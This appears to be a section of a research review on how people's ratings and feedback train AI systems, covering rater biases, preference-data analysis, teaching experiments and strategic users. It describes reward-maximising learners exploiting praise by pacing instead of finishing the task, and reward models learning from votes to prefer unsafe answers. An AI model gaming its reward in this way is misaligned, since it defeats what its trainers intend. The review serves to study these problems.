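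The search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests a human reader found, and missed many indirect ones. People also wrote these comments after reading several answers, so the result doesn't show that they could have described their preferences about length beforehand. Still, it fits the findings of Morris and colleagues. People's reports seem more useful when they concern a concrete feature people have noticed, and developers who want to know how long answers should be could ask about length directly.

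The reasons participants gave for individual choices were less informative about such features. A reason such as "it was factual" was closely associated with how factual the person thought the answer was (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely with any measured property of the text (0.05 at most). Participants gave both reports at the end of the conversation, and may have worked backwards from their choice. In the swapped-choice experiment of *Aligning to Illusions* (50 annotators, 200 swaps), some annotators did this when they missed the swap and justified the answer they had rejected. Others who reported no swap gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, so explanations given afterwards are not always invented.

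### Poor insight, poor measures or changing tastes

Chen and colleagues compare several explanations for the weak link between priorities and the text measures. Their evidence favours a mismatch between the measures and what people meant, since the link appeared once they measured perceived qualities. They are cautious about this because the perception scores average over many raters and cover only answers that someone had chosen as the best. Part of the improvement may come from the averaging, since averages contain less noise than a single text measure. The 21 models' reputations for different qualities also had an average correlation of 0.92, which makes it hard to separate a preference for factual models from a preference for models that are good overall.

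Participants also rewarded length more after long messages and in conversations about controversial topics. Someone who wants a short answer about a recipe and a long one about abortion has no single length weight to report, and a survey taken beforehand would not capture the difference even if they knew their own preferences perfectly.

Raters may still have poor insight into what their ratings reward. PRISM can't settle this for individuals, because six conversations are too few to measure reliably what one person's ratings reward. People differed in how much weight they gave to length, and the differences were stable enough to detect across the whole sample. But weights estimated from two halves of one person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average.

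Personal information did little to improve prediction either. A shared model ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly, and the best addition, people's written comments, raised that by 0.13 percentage points. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same participants, also found only marginal gains from training on one person's preferences.

### How strongly raters reward length and confidence

People also tend to choose longer answers in other datasets, but the size of the preference varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a small but consistent tendency for chosen answers to be longer than rejected ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, the preference for length was strongest in Hindi, where people judging relevance favoured the longer answer 85.6% of the time. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically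 longer, but that higher preference scores went with worse results on the criteria that matter for patients' safety.

The clinical case looks most like a mistake by the raters, since they could hardly have wanted less safe answers. Elsewhere, length and quality are hard to separate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of texts that differed in quality, and the better text was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. The study then generated new versions with the lengths reversed and brought annotators back to judge the pairs again. It still concluded that it could not isolate a bias toward length, because longer texts may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text to a set length may change its quality.

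Averages can also hide opposing tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that differing tastes for length and detail played a part in about four in ten. An annotator who knows they prefer short answers may still be helping to train a wordy model, because training pools their labels with everyone else's.

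Experimental evidence suggests that raters respond to an answer's confidence when they mean to judge its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness. Assertiveness correlated 0.68 with quality. This could be because good answers tend to sound confident, but that doesn't explain the error marks as well. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. In cautious answers, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

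Those workers were asked only whether the answer contained a factual error, and tone still affected whether they saw one. If asked for a reason, they would presumably have cited the facts. Hosking and colleagues' own checks are not a neutral standard, since they knew what the experiment was about. The models also date from 2023, but the mechanism requires only that checking facts takes effort and that confidence sounds like knowledge, which is probably truer of today's more fluent systems.

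### Finding preferences without guessing them first

Chen's and Hosking's teams could test only the features they had thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method for finding features that nobody has named in advance.

1. Software converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reconstruct these differences from a few active features at a time. They used 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
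2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't fit.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for the difference in length.

The first two steps identify what raters could choose between, without using the labels. These options can differ even when the instructions are the same. Annotators for PRISM and for a dataset called Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that researchers had told to produce diverse values, and they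 differed more in content. Annotators can't express even a strong preference between secular and traditional values if both answers are always secular.

The third step uses the labels. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The features recovered about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so they capture much, but not all, of what a model could learn from the data. The table shows some of the preferences the researchers found.

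| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, comparisons published by Anthropic | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
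| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit votes | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

PRISM's participants penalised both strong opinions and refusals to give one, which suggests that they wanted models to engage with the question in a fairly balanced way. Raters also disagree across datasets. LMArena's visitors voted against refusals, often preferring toxic content, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred models to refuse harmful requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so annotators who wanted a serious answer may offset a Reddit user's upvote for a joke.

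The sustainability result illustrates how raters could misjudge a label's effect even if they knew exactly why they gave it. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. An annotator who wanted a holiday recommendation and got advice about eco-friendly hotels would reasonably pick the other answer. From thousands of such picks, a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about climate policy.

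Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why they preferred an answer. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active in each pair of answers, and 60.4% matched at least one. The rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Annotators were therefore often naming real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have influenced their choices. A feature counts as active whenever the answers differ on it, even if it has no influence on the label.

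Movva and colleagues also tested how one preference affects a reward model. They took LMArena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and reversed up to 1,000 labels so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer in 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, which means it had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not suffer. Visitors who voted against a refusal may only have been annoyed that the chatbot wouldn't do what was asked. They probably knew why they voted that way, but the dataset doesn't show whether they expected to make a reward model less safe.

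### When the same person gives different ratings

All these comparisons assume that raters have reasonably steady preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant said "Hello" to a model, received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

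Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the message, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 57% as ratings without a real preference behind them, like the greeting. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. One participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it could look either balanced or evasive. If so, the participant might have explained each rating correctly at the time and still been unable to say what they generally reward.

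In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. One annotator rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Random errors do limited damage in a large dataset because they tend to cancel out, but these errors pulled the results toward permissiveness. That is why removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on the 18.6% of prompts mentioned earlier.

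Part of this pattern may be an artefact of the scale. An annotator who rates every dangerous request between 90 and 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would have the same effect on majority verdicts, but it would be less clear that they had worse judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. They also argue against attributing the inconsistency to carelessness, since it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

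### The forecast that nobody asked for

The people in these datasets told researchers what they valued, which answer they preferred and sometimes why, but nobody asked them what a model would learn from their ratings. A rater can understand their own preferences without being able to predict what a model will learn from them, and the reverse is also possible. The annotators who rejected irrelevant advice about sustainability could have explained their choices perfectly and still been surprised by the reward model. A rater who doesn't know that length sways them might still predict that training will make answers longer, because they have seen chatbots become wordier.

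*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) comes closer to testing foresight. In its experiment, participants conveyed their preferences to an AI model either by making choices or by writing instructions, and then decided which version of the AI should act for them, with money at stake. The version based on their choices matched their preferences better, apparently because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Many participants chose the less accurate version. They had misjudged whether their choices or their instructions conveyed their preferences better, but they only had to pick a version, without saying what either had learned.

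## Teaching experiments: what people expect a learner to take from feedback

Rating records show what people rewarded, but not what they wanted a model to learn. In teaching experiments, researchers set the lesson in advance. They give people a simple learner, such as a simulated robot or an image recogniser, and a task to teach it, then compare the intended lesson with what the learner picked up. Participants usually have a learner to themselves and can watch it respond. Few studies ask them to predict the outcome in words, so most of the evidence about their expectations comes from how they teach.

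### Rewards meant as messages

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. As Sophie tried actions in a kitchen, players could send a reward or punishment at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to an object by clicking on that object. The learning algorithm ignored the object and treated every reward as a judgment of the situation Sophie had just reached.

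The instructions described these signals as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No step in baking the cake could have earned that reward, so the researchers concluded that players were pointing out what to pick up next. But if Sophie had just put down the spoon, the reward made that action more likely.

Players also gave far more rewards than punishments (about 70% were rewards), and most did so from the start, when Sophie was still getting things wrong. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Players were therefore using a single number to give verdicts, directions and encouragement, but the algorithm could use only the verdicts. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance as well, and its learning improved on several measures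 in a second user study.

### How praise can send a learner in circles

A standard reinforcement learner treats rewards as a quantity to maximise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a learner that treats praise as a sign that the last action was correct. When the task is to press one particular lever, both learners end up pressing it, but they can behave very differently when a task takes several steps.

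Suppose a dog called Fido has to walk four steps along a path to the house. The owner gives one point of praise for each step toward the house and nothing for a step away, and the lesson ends when Fido goes in. Walking straight home earns four points. A learner that maximises praise can earn more by stopping in front of the door and repeatedly stepping back and forward. Twenty steps of this pacing earn ten points without Fido going in.

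An impatient learner can still get stuck pacing. Suppose each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less to the learner. From the tile in front of the door, going in is worth 1 point, while pacing forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. The owner could fix this by giving more than about 4.7 points for going in, or by taking away a point for every step back, so that each round of pacing loses more than it gains (−1 + 0.9 = −0.1). A learner that treats praise as a sign of correctness needs neither fix, because it learns that all four steps were right and goes home.

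In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested what kind of learner people assume they are teaching. They asked 39 online participants to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by a path around a garden, on a grid of nine tiles. Each participant saw every possible move once, each made by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up each participant's responses along a six-step loop that follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Only one person's feedback followed the pattern that suits a reward-maximising learner.

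Participants also answered questions about what dogs like, and 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. A teacher who scolds the two steps into the garden and praises the other four gives the dog that mixture on each lap. So most participants knew a dog would like the mixture and gave it anyway. They may not have added up their own rewards. Ho and colleagues think instead that people expect a learner to work out what the teacher means.

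Some participants gave feedback that was even easier to exploit. In the 2019 analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues identified 16 participants who praised almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Eleven of the 16 had written beforehand that the dog should reach the house, so most had understood the task.

One objection is that a scale running from shocks to treats, with "bad dog" and "good dog" in between, mixes physical rewards with messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, giving half only physical responses to choose from and half only verbal ones. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group. Similarly, in experiments on punishment between people, *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that costs the offender nothing but carries a message to work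 as well as a costly one.

### Praise that depends on the learner's record

People also adjust their feedback to how well the learner has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the area for some participants, took a safe detour for others, and took the shortest safe route for the rest. In the third round, every participant's dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback people gave on the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

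| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden area | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people reward improvement. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose crossing the forbidden area is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for the worst dog and −4 for the best. For a dog that already takes the detour, the advantage is 0, yet participants clearly punished it. Advantage therefore explains why the feedback changes sign, but not why participants punished a dog that had stopped improving.

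A learner that treats ratings as fixed values can respond to this kind of teaching by doing the opposite of what the trainer intends. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once to encourage it to keep doing so, but it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for moving.

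Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any reward strengthens the action it follows. It learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how it worked. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

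If chatbot users rate in the same way, a thumbs-down may mean "worse than I expect from this model". An answer that pleased people last year could get a poor rating today even if nobody's tastes had changed. This should affect comparisons less, because the annotator judges each answer against another one on the screen.

### Choosing examples to teach from

A learner cannot collect praise from labels, but labellers still have to guess what it will learn from them. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), Hong, Lee and colleagues asked 100 online workers to train an image recogniser to distinguish three similar household objects, such as spice jars. Each worker took 30 photos of each object, tested the recogniser on 15 new photos, and then trained it again from scratch. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone".

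Most workers realised that this called for varied photos, and 77 workers varied the distance, angle, background or lighting for at least one object. Only 11 varied all four, and 47 varied something for only one or two of the three objects. The other 23 workers included no variety. Five people said that the photos needed to be consistent, and one described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same." Thirty near-identical photos give a recogniser little more information than one. It can also use anything else that the photos share, such as a kitchen counter, just as the reward model in the two-weight example could use length.

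Many of the workers who thought printed labels were important assumed that the recogniser would read them. One spoke of it "recognizing the different cereals by name", although it only matched visual patterns. Four workers photographed the contents as well as the container, for example by tipping out some cinnamon. A person knows that the jar and the powder are the same product, but to the recogniser they were unrelated images with the same training label. Others reasoned well about what the recogniser might confuse. One worker suspected that it had mistaken curry for cumin because the black stove behind the curry resembled the cumin's black cap.

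In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) studied novices who trained a sketch recogniser step by step. They found that the order of the sketches mattered, especially early on. Simple operations on drawings helped the novices understand the recogniser, but some inherent properties of deep neural networks confused them.

Children make some of the same assumptions as adults. For *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues worked with 14 children aged 7 to 13, who trained Google's Teachable Machine to recognise folded paper shapes through a webcam. Three children waved their shapes during training because they believed the recogniser could detect movement, but it classified each frame separately. Others unintentionally trained it on whatever else was in view. One boy wore a blue coat while teaching it a blue paper ghost,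 and the coat alone could then trigger the ghost label.

Unlike most earlier software for children, this program showed a confidence score for each possible label. The children took 100% as a sign of success and a flickering score as a sign of confusion. One boy got a better, steadier score by covering the camera with coloured stickers, but his recogniser then identified colours instead of the shapes it was meant to identify.

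### Does watching the learner correct the mistake?

All of these teachers could see some result of their teaching, and the results corrected some beliefs but not others.

| Study | Mistaken expectation | What people could see | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomaz and colleagues | Rewarding an object has a special effect | The robot's actions throughout the session | Many players stopped rewarding objects |
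| Ho and colleagues | Praising each correct step will get the task finished | Ten rounds of up to ten steps | People cut their praise no faster when learners exploited it |
| Hong and colleagues | Photos without variety are good enough | Results on 15 test photos | 3 of 23 people added variety at the second attempt |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | The recogniser detects movement | Their own tests, then a demonstration to the group | Problems appeared only in the demonstration |

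Sophie's players had the easiest discovery to make, which was that clicking on an object made no difference. Many told the interviewers that it "did not seem to be working". They also learned that the robot improved in sudden jumps, often after a restart, and gave more feedback once they saw that it helped. These players had more experience of machine learning than most people, which may have made both discoveries easier.

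Ho and colleagues set a harder problem in three experiments with 180 people each. This time the virtual dogs or children really learned from the feedback. Some used algorithms that treated praise as a signal, and people taught them the whole task. Others maximised reward, and these learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there and never reached the destination. The task was possible, because simulated teachers that gave a large reward only for arriving could train every type of learner. The participants kept praising the intermediate steps even though they believed that a bonus depended on their success. Generally, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it.

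Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier experiment in the series, 37 people watched a dog improve on a fixed schedule, and their estimates of its skill correlated with its actual skill at 0.95 on average. People can evidently tell how well a learner is doing without realising that their own praise makes it fail. A learner pacing outside a door also looks like one that hasn't understood yet, so it is natural to praise its next correct step.

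Continued success has more effect on people's feedback. When a dog in another experiment performed perfectly for seven rounds, 41 participants gradually reduced their praise, until the six-step loop no longer clearly gave the dog a net gain in reward. They probably cut back because the dog no longer needed encouragement, as MacGlashan and colleagues' account would predict, rather than because they had noticed the loop.

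In the photo study, the workers' own tests made it hard to learn from feedback. Thirty of the 100 workers used test photos with no variety, and a recogniser trained on near-identical photos can score very well on more of the same. The 22 workers who said they would change nothing averaged 0.98 out of 1 on their own tests. For the others, a low score showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem. The average for all workers was 0.746 on the first attempt and 0.749 on the second, despite the offer of a three-dollar bonus for improvement. Fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that workers were trying to make their training photos match their test photos. Because workers chose their own test photos, the scores don't measure how well the recognisers would have done on other photos. Two attempts may also be too few to learn from.

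The children learned more when they swapped recognisers and tested each other's. The new user's face or clothes often produced the wrong label, and the owner discovered that the program had learned more than the paper shape. Even then, children could still misdiagnose an error they had seen. The boy in the blue coat retrained his recogniser eight times. After an adult pointed out the coat, he ducked out of the picture, which put more of the background in view and caused new errors that he blamed on the light. Adults questioned the children throughout, so the study doesn't show what the children would have worked out alone.

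### From small learners to large models

Annotators of large models have much less information to work with. *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how companies typically built a machine learning system at the time. A project's owner wrote guidelines and sent perhaps 50,000 examples to outside labellers, engineers trained and tested a model, and one cycle took weeks. The owner examined the labels and the engineers saw the model's failures, but the labellers did neither. Annotators who compare chatbot answers are in much the same position. They see new answers to judge, but not how their earlier labels changed the model.

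This also prevents them from revising their labels in light of the result. Simard and colleagues give the example of someone labelling web pages about gardening who first counts pages about botanical gardens and later decides that they don't belong. A person training their own model can go back and relabel the early pages, although it is tedious. An annotator who has submitted a batch usually can't, so the early labels stay in the data.

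Showing annotators the finished model would not solve the problem, because training pools their labels with those of thousands of others. An annotator would have to pick out the effect of a few hundred labels on a model that had also changed for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues' participants didn't connect their praise with their learner's pacing, even though they had supplied every reward it received.

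The experiments may exaggerate the difficulty in other respects. The praise loop requires a task with several steps, so it would not arise in a chatbot trained on ratings of single answers, but it could in an AI agent that earns approval for each step of a long task. Some of the misconceptions are also out of date. The 2020 recogniser could not read the text on a cereal box, but many current models can. Chatbots also respond to what people mean when they type "good, but shorter", so users may expect a thumbs-up to convey their intentions just as well, even though training may reduce it to a score. None of these experiments tested whether users expect this.

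Annotators may not think of themselves as teachers. Their instructions ask which answer is better, and Milli and Dragan's analysis suggests that even people told to teach don't always do so. An annotator who only reports a preference won't reward an empty bowl to show a model what to pick up next. But the participants in these experiments had a goal to compare the learner with, while an annotator who hasn't thought about what a label should teach has no such goal to check the finished model against.

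## Experiments that change what people believe about the training

In the averaging example, Ana exaggerated her rating once she knew how the system would use it. Experiments can test whether real people react the same way. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group that a system will learn from their behaviour, tell another group something different, and give both the same task. If the groups behave differently, what the researchers said caused the difference, even if it was untrue.

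### Giving up money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

In the five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people responded to offers from other participants and from an AI. The researchers told some participants in each study that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In all five studies, these participants insisted on fairer splits, whether or not they would benefit from the training themselves. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when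 training AI*.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, gives detailed results for two experiments of this design. Each player saw 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, 110 players were training an AI that they expected to face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The training group accepted fewer offers of $3 or less but treated larger offers much as the others did. The second experiment added people training an AI that only other participants would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves.

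The published test statistics imply that the gap in accepting unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was about 0.62 for people training an AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training one for others. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

However, players gave up very little money. The researchers paid them 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, rejecting all twelve unfair offers cost a player five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might care less about an AI's fairness if it cost them more. They also suggest that people who trained an AI for others may have hoped others would do the same for them.

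Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that players still gave up money after the researchers removed a webcam icon that had reminded them an AI was learning from their choices. The removal matters because the icon might have made players behave better simply by making them feel watched.

### Did the players foresee what they were teaching?

The researchers did not ask players about their motives or strategies. Kool told the university that players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

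The players also couldn't know whether rejecting offers would work, because the researchers didn't say how the AI would learn. Suppose it learns to make whichever offer earns it the most on average. A $5 offer that everyone accepts leaves the AI with $5. A $2 offer leaves it with $8 if the player accepts and nothing otherwise, so the unfair offer earns more if players accept it more than 62.5% of the time. If players lowered their acceptance rate from 90% to 70%, they would lose money and the AI would still earn more from the unfair offer. If they lowered it to 60%, the AI would earn more by offering $5.

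A follow-up, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), tested players' foresight more directly by reversing what the AI was learning to do. Some players trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. A player who expects to make offers to this AI and wants to earn as much as possible should teach it to accept low ones. If it learns to accept $1 out of $10, the player can keep $9. Accepting low offers during training also earns more money immediately.

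Players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. Some players may have understood the consequences and preferred a fair AI to a profitable one, so their choices don't prove a lack of foresight. But those choices weaken the case that players in the original experiments had worked out what their rejections would teach the AI. People may play more strictly when they hear the word "training", whatever the AI will learn.

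The change in behaviour also persisted after the training ended. In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited players back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had previously trained one kept playing as they had in the first session. Government Technology reports that the first session took only about five minutes and the second came two or three days later. Treiman and colleagues describe the new behaviour as habitual, although players may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. In either case, annotators who have trained a model may label differently than if they never had, even when a developer tells them that a new batch of labels is only for research.

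Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and obtain consent, so they can't avoid the problem by saying nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool point out in *Opting In?* (2026) that this disclosure may change the behaviour the company records. People who agree to the training may also differ from those who refuse, which would make the data less representative even if nobody changed their behaviour.

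### Naive and strategic listeners

Players in the ultimatum game knew that an AI would learn from them, but not which of their actions mattered. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gave people that information and measured whether they used it. The experiment concerns recommendation algorithms, which learn from what people click, like and listen to.

They begin with a model of two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whichever way is most enjoyable at the time. If U(Z, B) is the enjoyment from responding to item Z with behaviour B, the naive user picks the B that makes U(Z, B) largest. A strategic user tries to maximise the expected total over all T items they will see:

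U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Strategic users consider how today's response will affect tomorrow's recommendations. Their predictions depend on how they believe the algorithm works, and that belief may be wrong.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of them. Suppose watching it gives the user 3 units of enjoyment and skipping it gives 0. If the user watches, every later video will be about cats and give 1 unit. If the user skips, later videos will be varied and give 2 units each. A naive user watches because 3 is more than 0. A strategic user with ten more videos to come compares 3 + 10 = 13 with 0 + 20 = 20 and skips. With only two more to come, the strategic user watches, because 3 + 2 = 5 is more than 0 + 4 = 4.

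If the strategic user believes that the platform counts likes but ignores viewing time, they can watch the video without liking it and expect 3 + 20 = 23 units. A strategic user's data can therefore change with how long they expect to use the platform and how they think it works, even if their taste in videos stays the same. Neither belief would affect a naive user's data.

### The music experiment

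To test these two predictions, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They excluded participants who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways, which left 657. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

The researchers varied two things independently, which produced six groups. They told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the remaining third no new information.

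In reality, the player picked the songs in both sessions at random. Participants could not change which songs came next, so the groups differed only in what they had heard about the algorithm and its purpose. The table shows the average effects on the number of songs people liked or disliked, the number they skipped within five seconds, and their clicks on other controls, such as pause.

| What the researchers told participants | Likes and dislikes | Fast skips | Other clicks |
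|---|---|---|---|
| Likes count more (compared with no information) | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time counts more (compared with no information) | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| You will get recommendations (compared with a study of general tastes) | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People who believed the algorithm tracked likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it tracked listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, as if they were sampling more music to give the system more feedback.

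One result fits the strategic model less well. Cen and colleagues predicted that information about likes or listening time would affect people more if they expected recommendations, because they had more to gain from using the right signal. They found no clear evidence of this. They suggest that people bring habits from real platforms and already assume that likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. People who expected no recommendations may also have wanted to help the researchers by communicating clearly. They would still have been responding to a belief about the algorithm, but not trying to get better songs.

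### Were participants doing what was expected of them?

A participant who hears that an algorithm responds to likes may conclude that the researchers want more likes. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why a demand effect can't explain their results.

Each participant heard only one of two descriptions of the study's purpose, and neither explained how the algorithm worked, so participants had little basis for guessing how the researchers expected them to behave. Those who expected recommendations still behaved differently on every measure.

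Second, participants also changed behaviour that the researchers hadn't mentioned. People who read the instructions about listening time used likes and dislikes less, although those instructions didn't cover likes. Participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that weren't in any of the instructions. Cen and colleagues also cite the likes group, who varied their listening time less, but this difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

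Third, participants' responses differed by age. The prospect of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older participants to make 1.3 more. Older participants increased their likes and dislikes more, though this age difference could be due to chance. A shared wish to please the researchers should not make age groups behave differently.

The first reason is the most convincing, but the promise of personal recommendations may instead have just made the task more interesting, and interested people click more. Extra interest is harder to credit for the drop in likes among people who heard about listening time. That drop suggests people had assumed likes mattered and used them less when they thought something else mattered more.

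### What people say they do on real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the rest of the answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation for the 47% figure was a large 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it. The figure is therefore a rough estimate for this group of online participants.

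The answers show that a single label can be misleading. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with similar ones. A YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, to stop the site from pigeonholing them. A system that treated these labels as honest reports would misjudge all of their tastes, though the first participant might still get more punk.

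Strategic feedback also makes it hard to compare two versions of a system. If an update leads to more likes, users may enjoy the new recommendations more, or they may enjoy them less and be liking more items to steer the algorithm elsewhere. Chatbot developers could face the same problem. When OpenAI revealed that it had trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it gave users a new reason to think about the effect of their ratings. Any later change in the ratings could reflect that knowledge as well as a change in the model.

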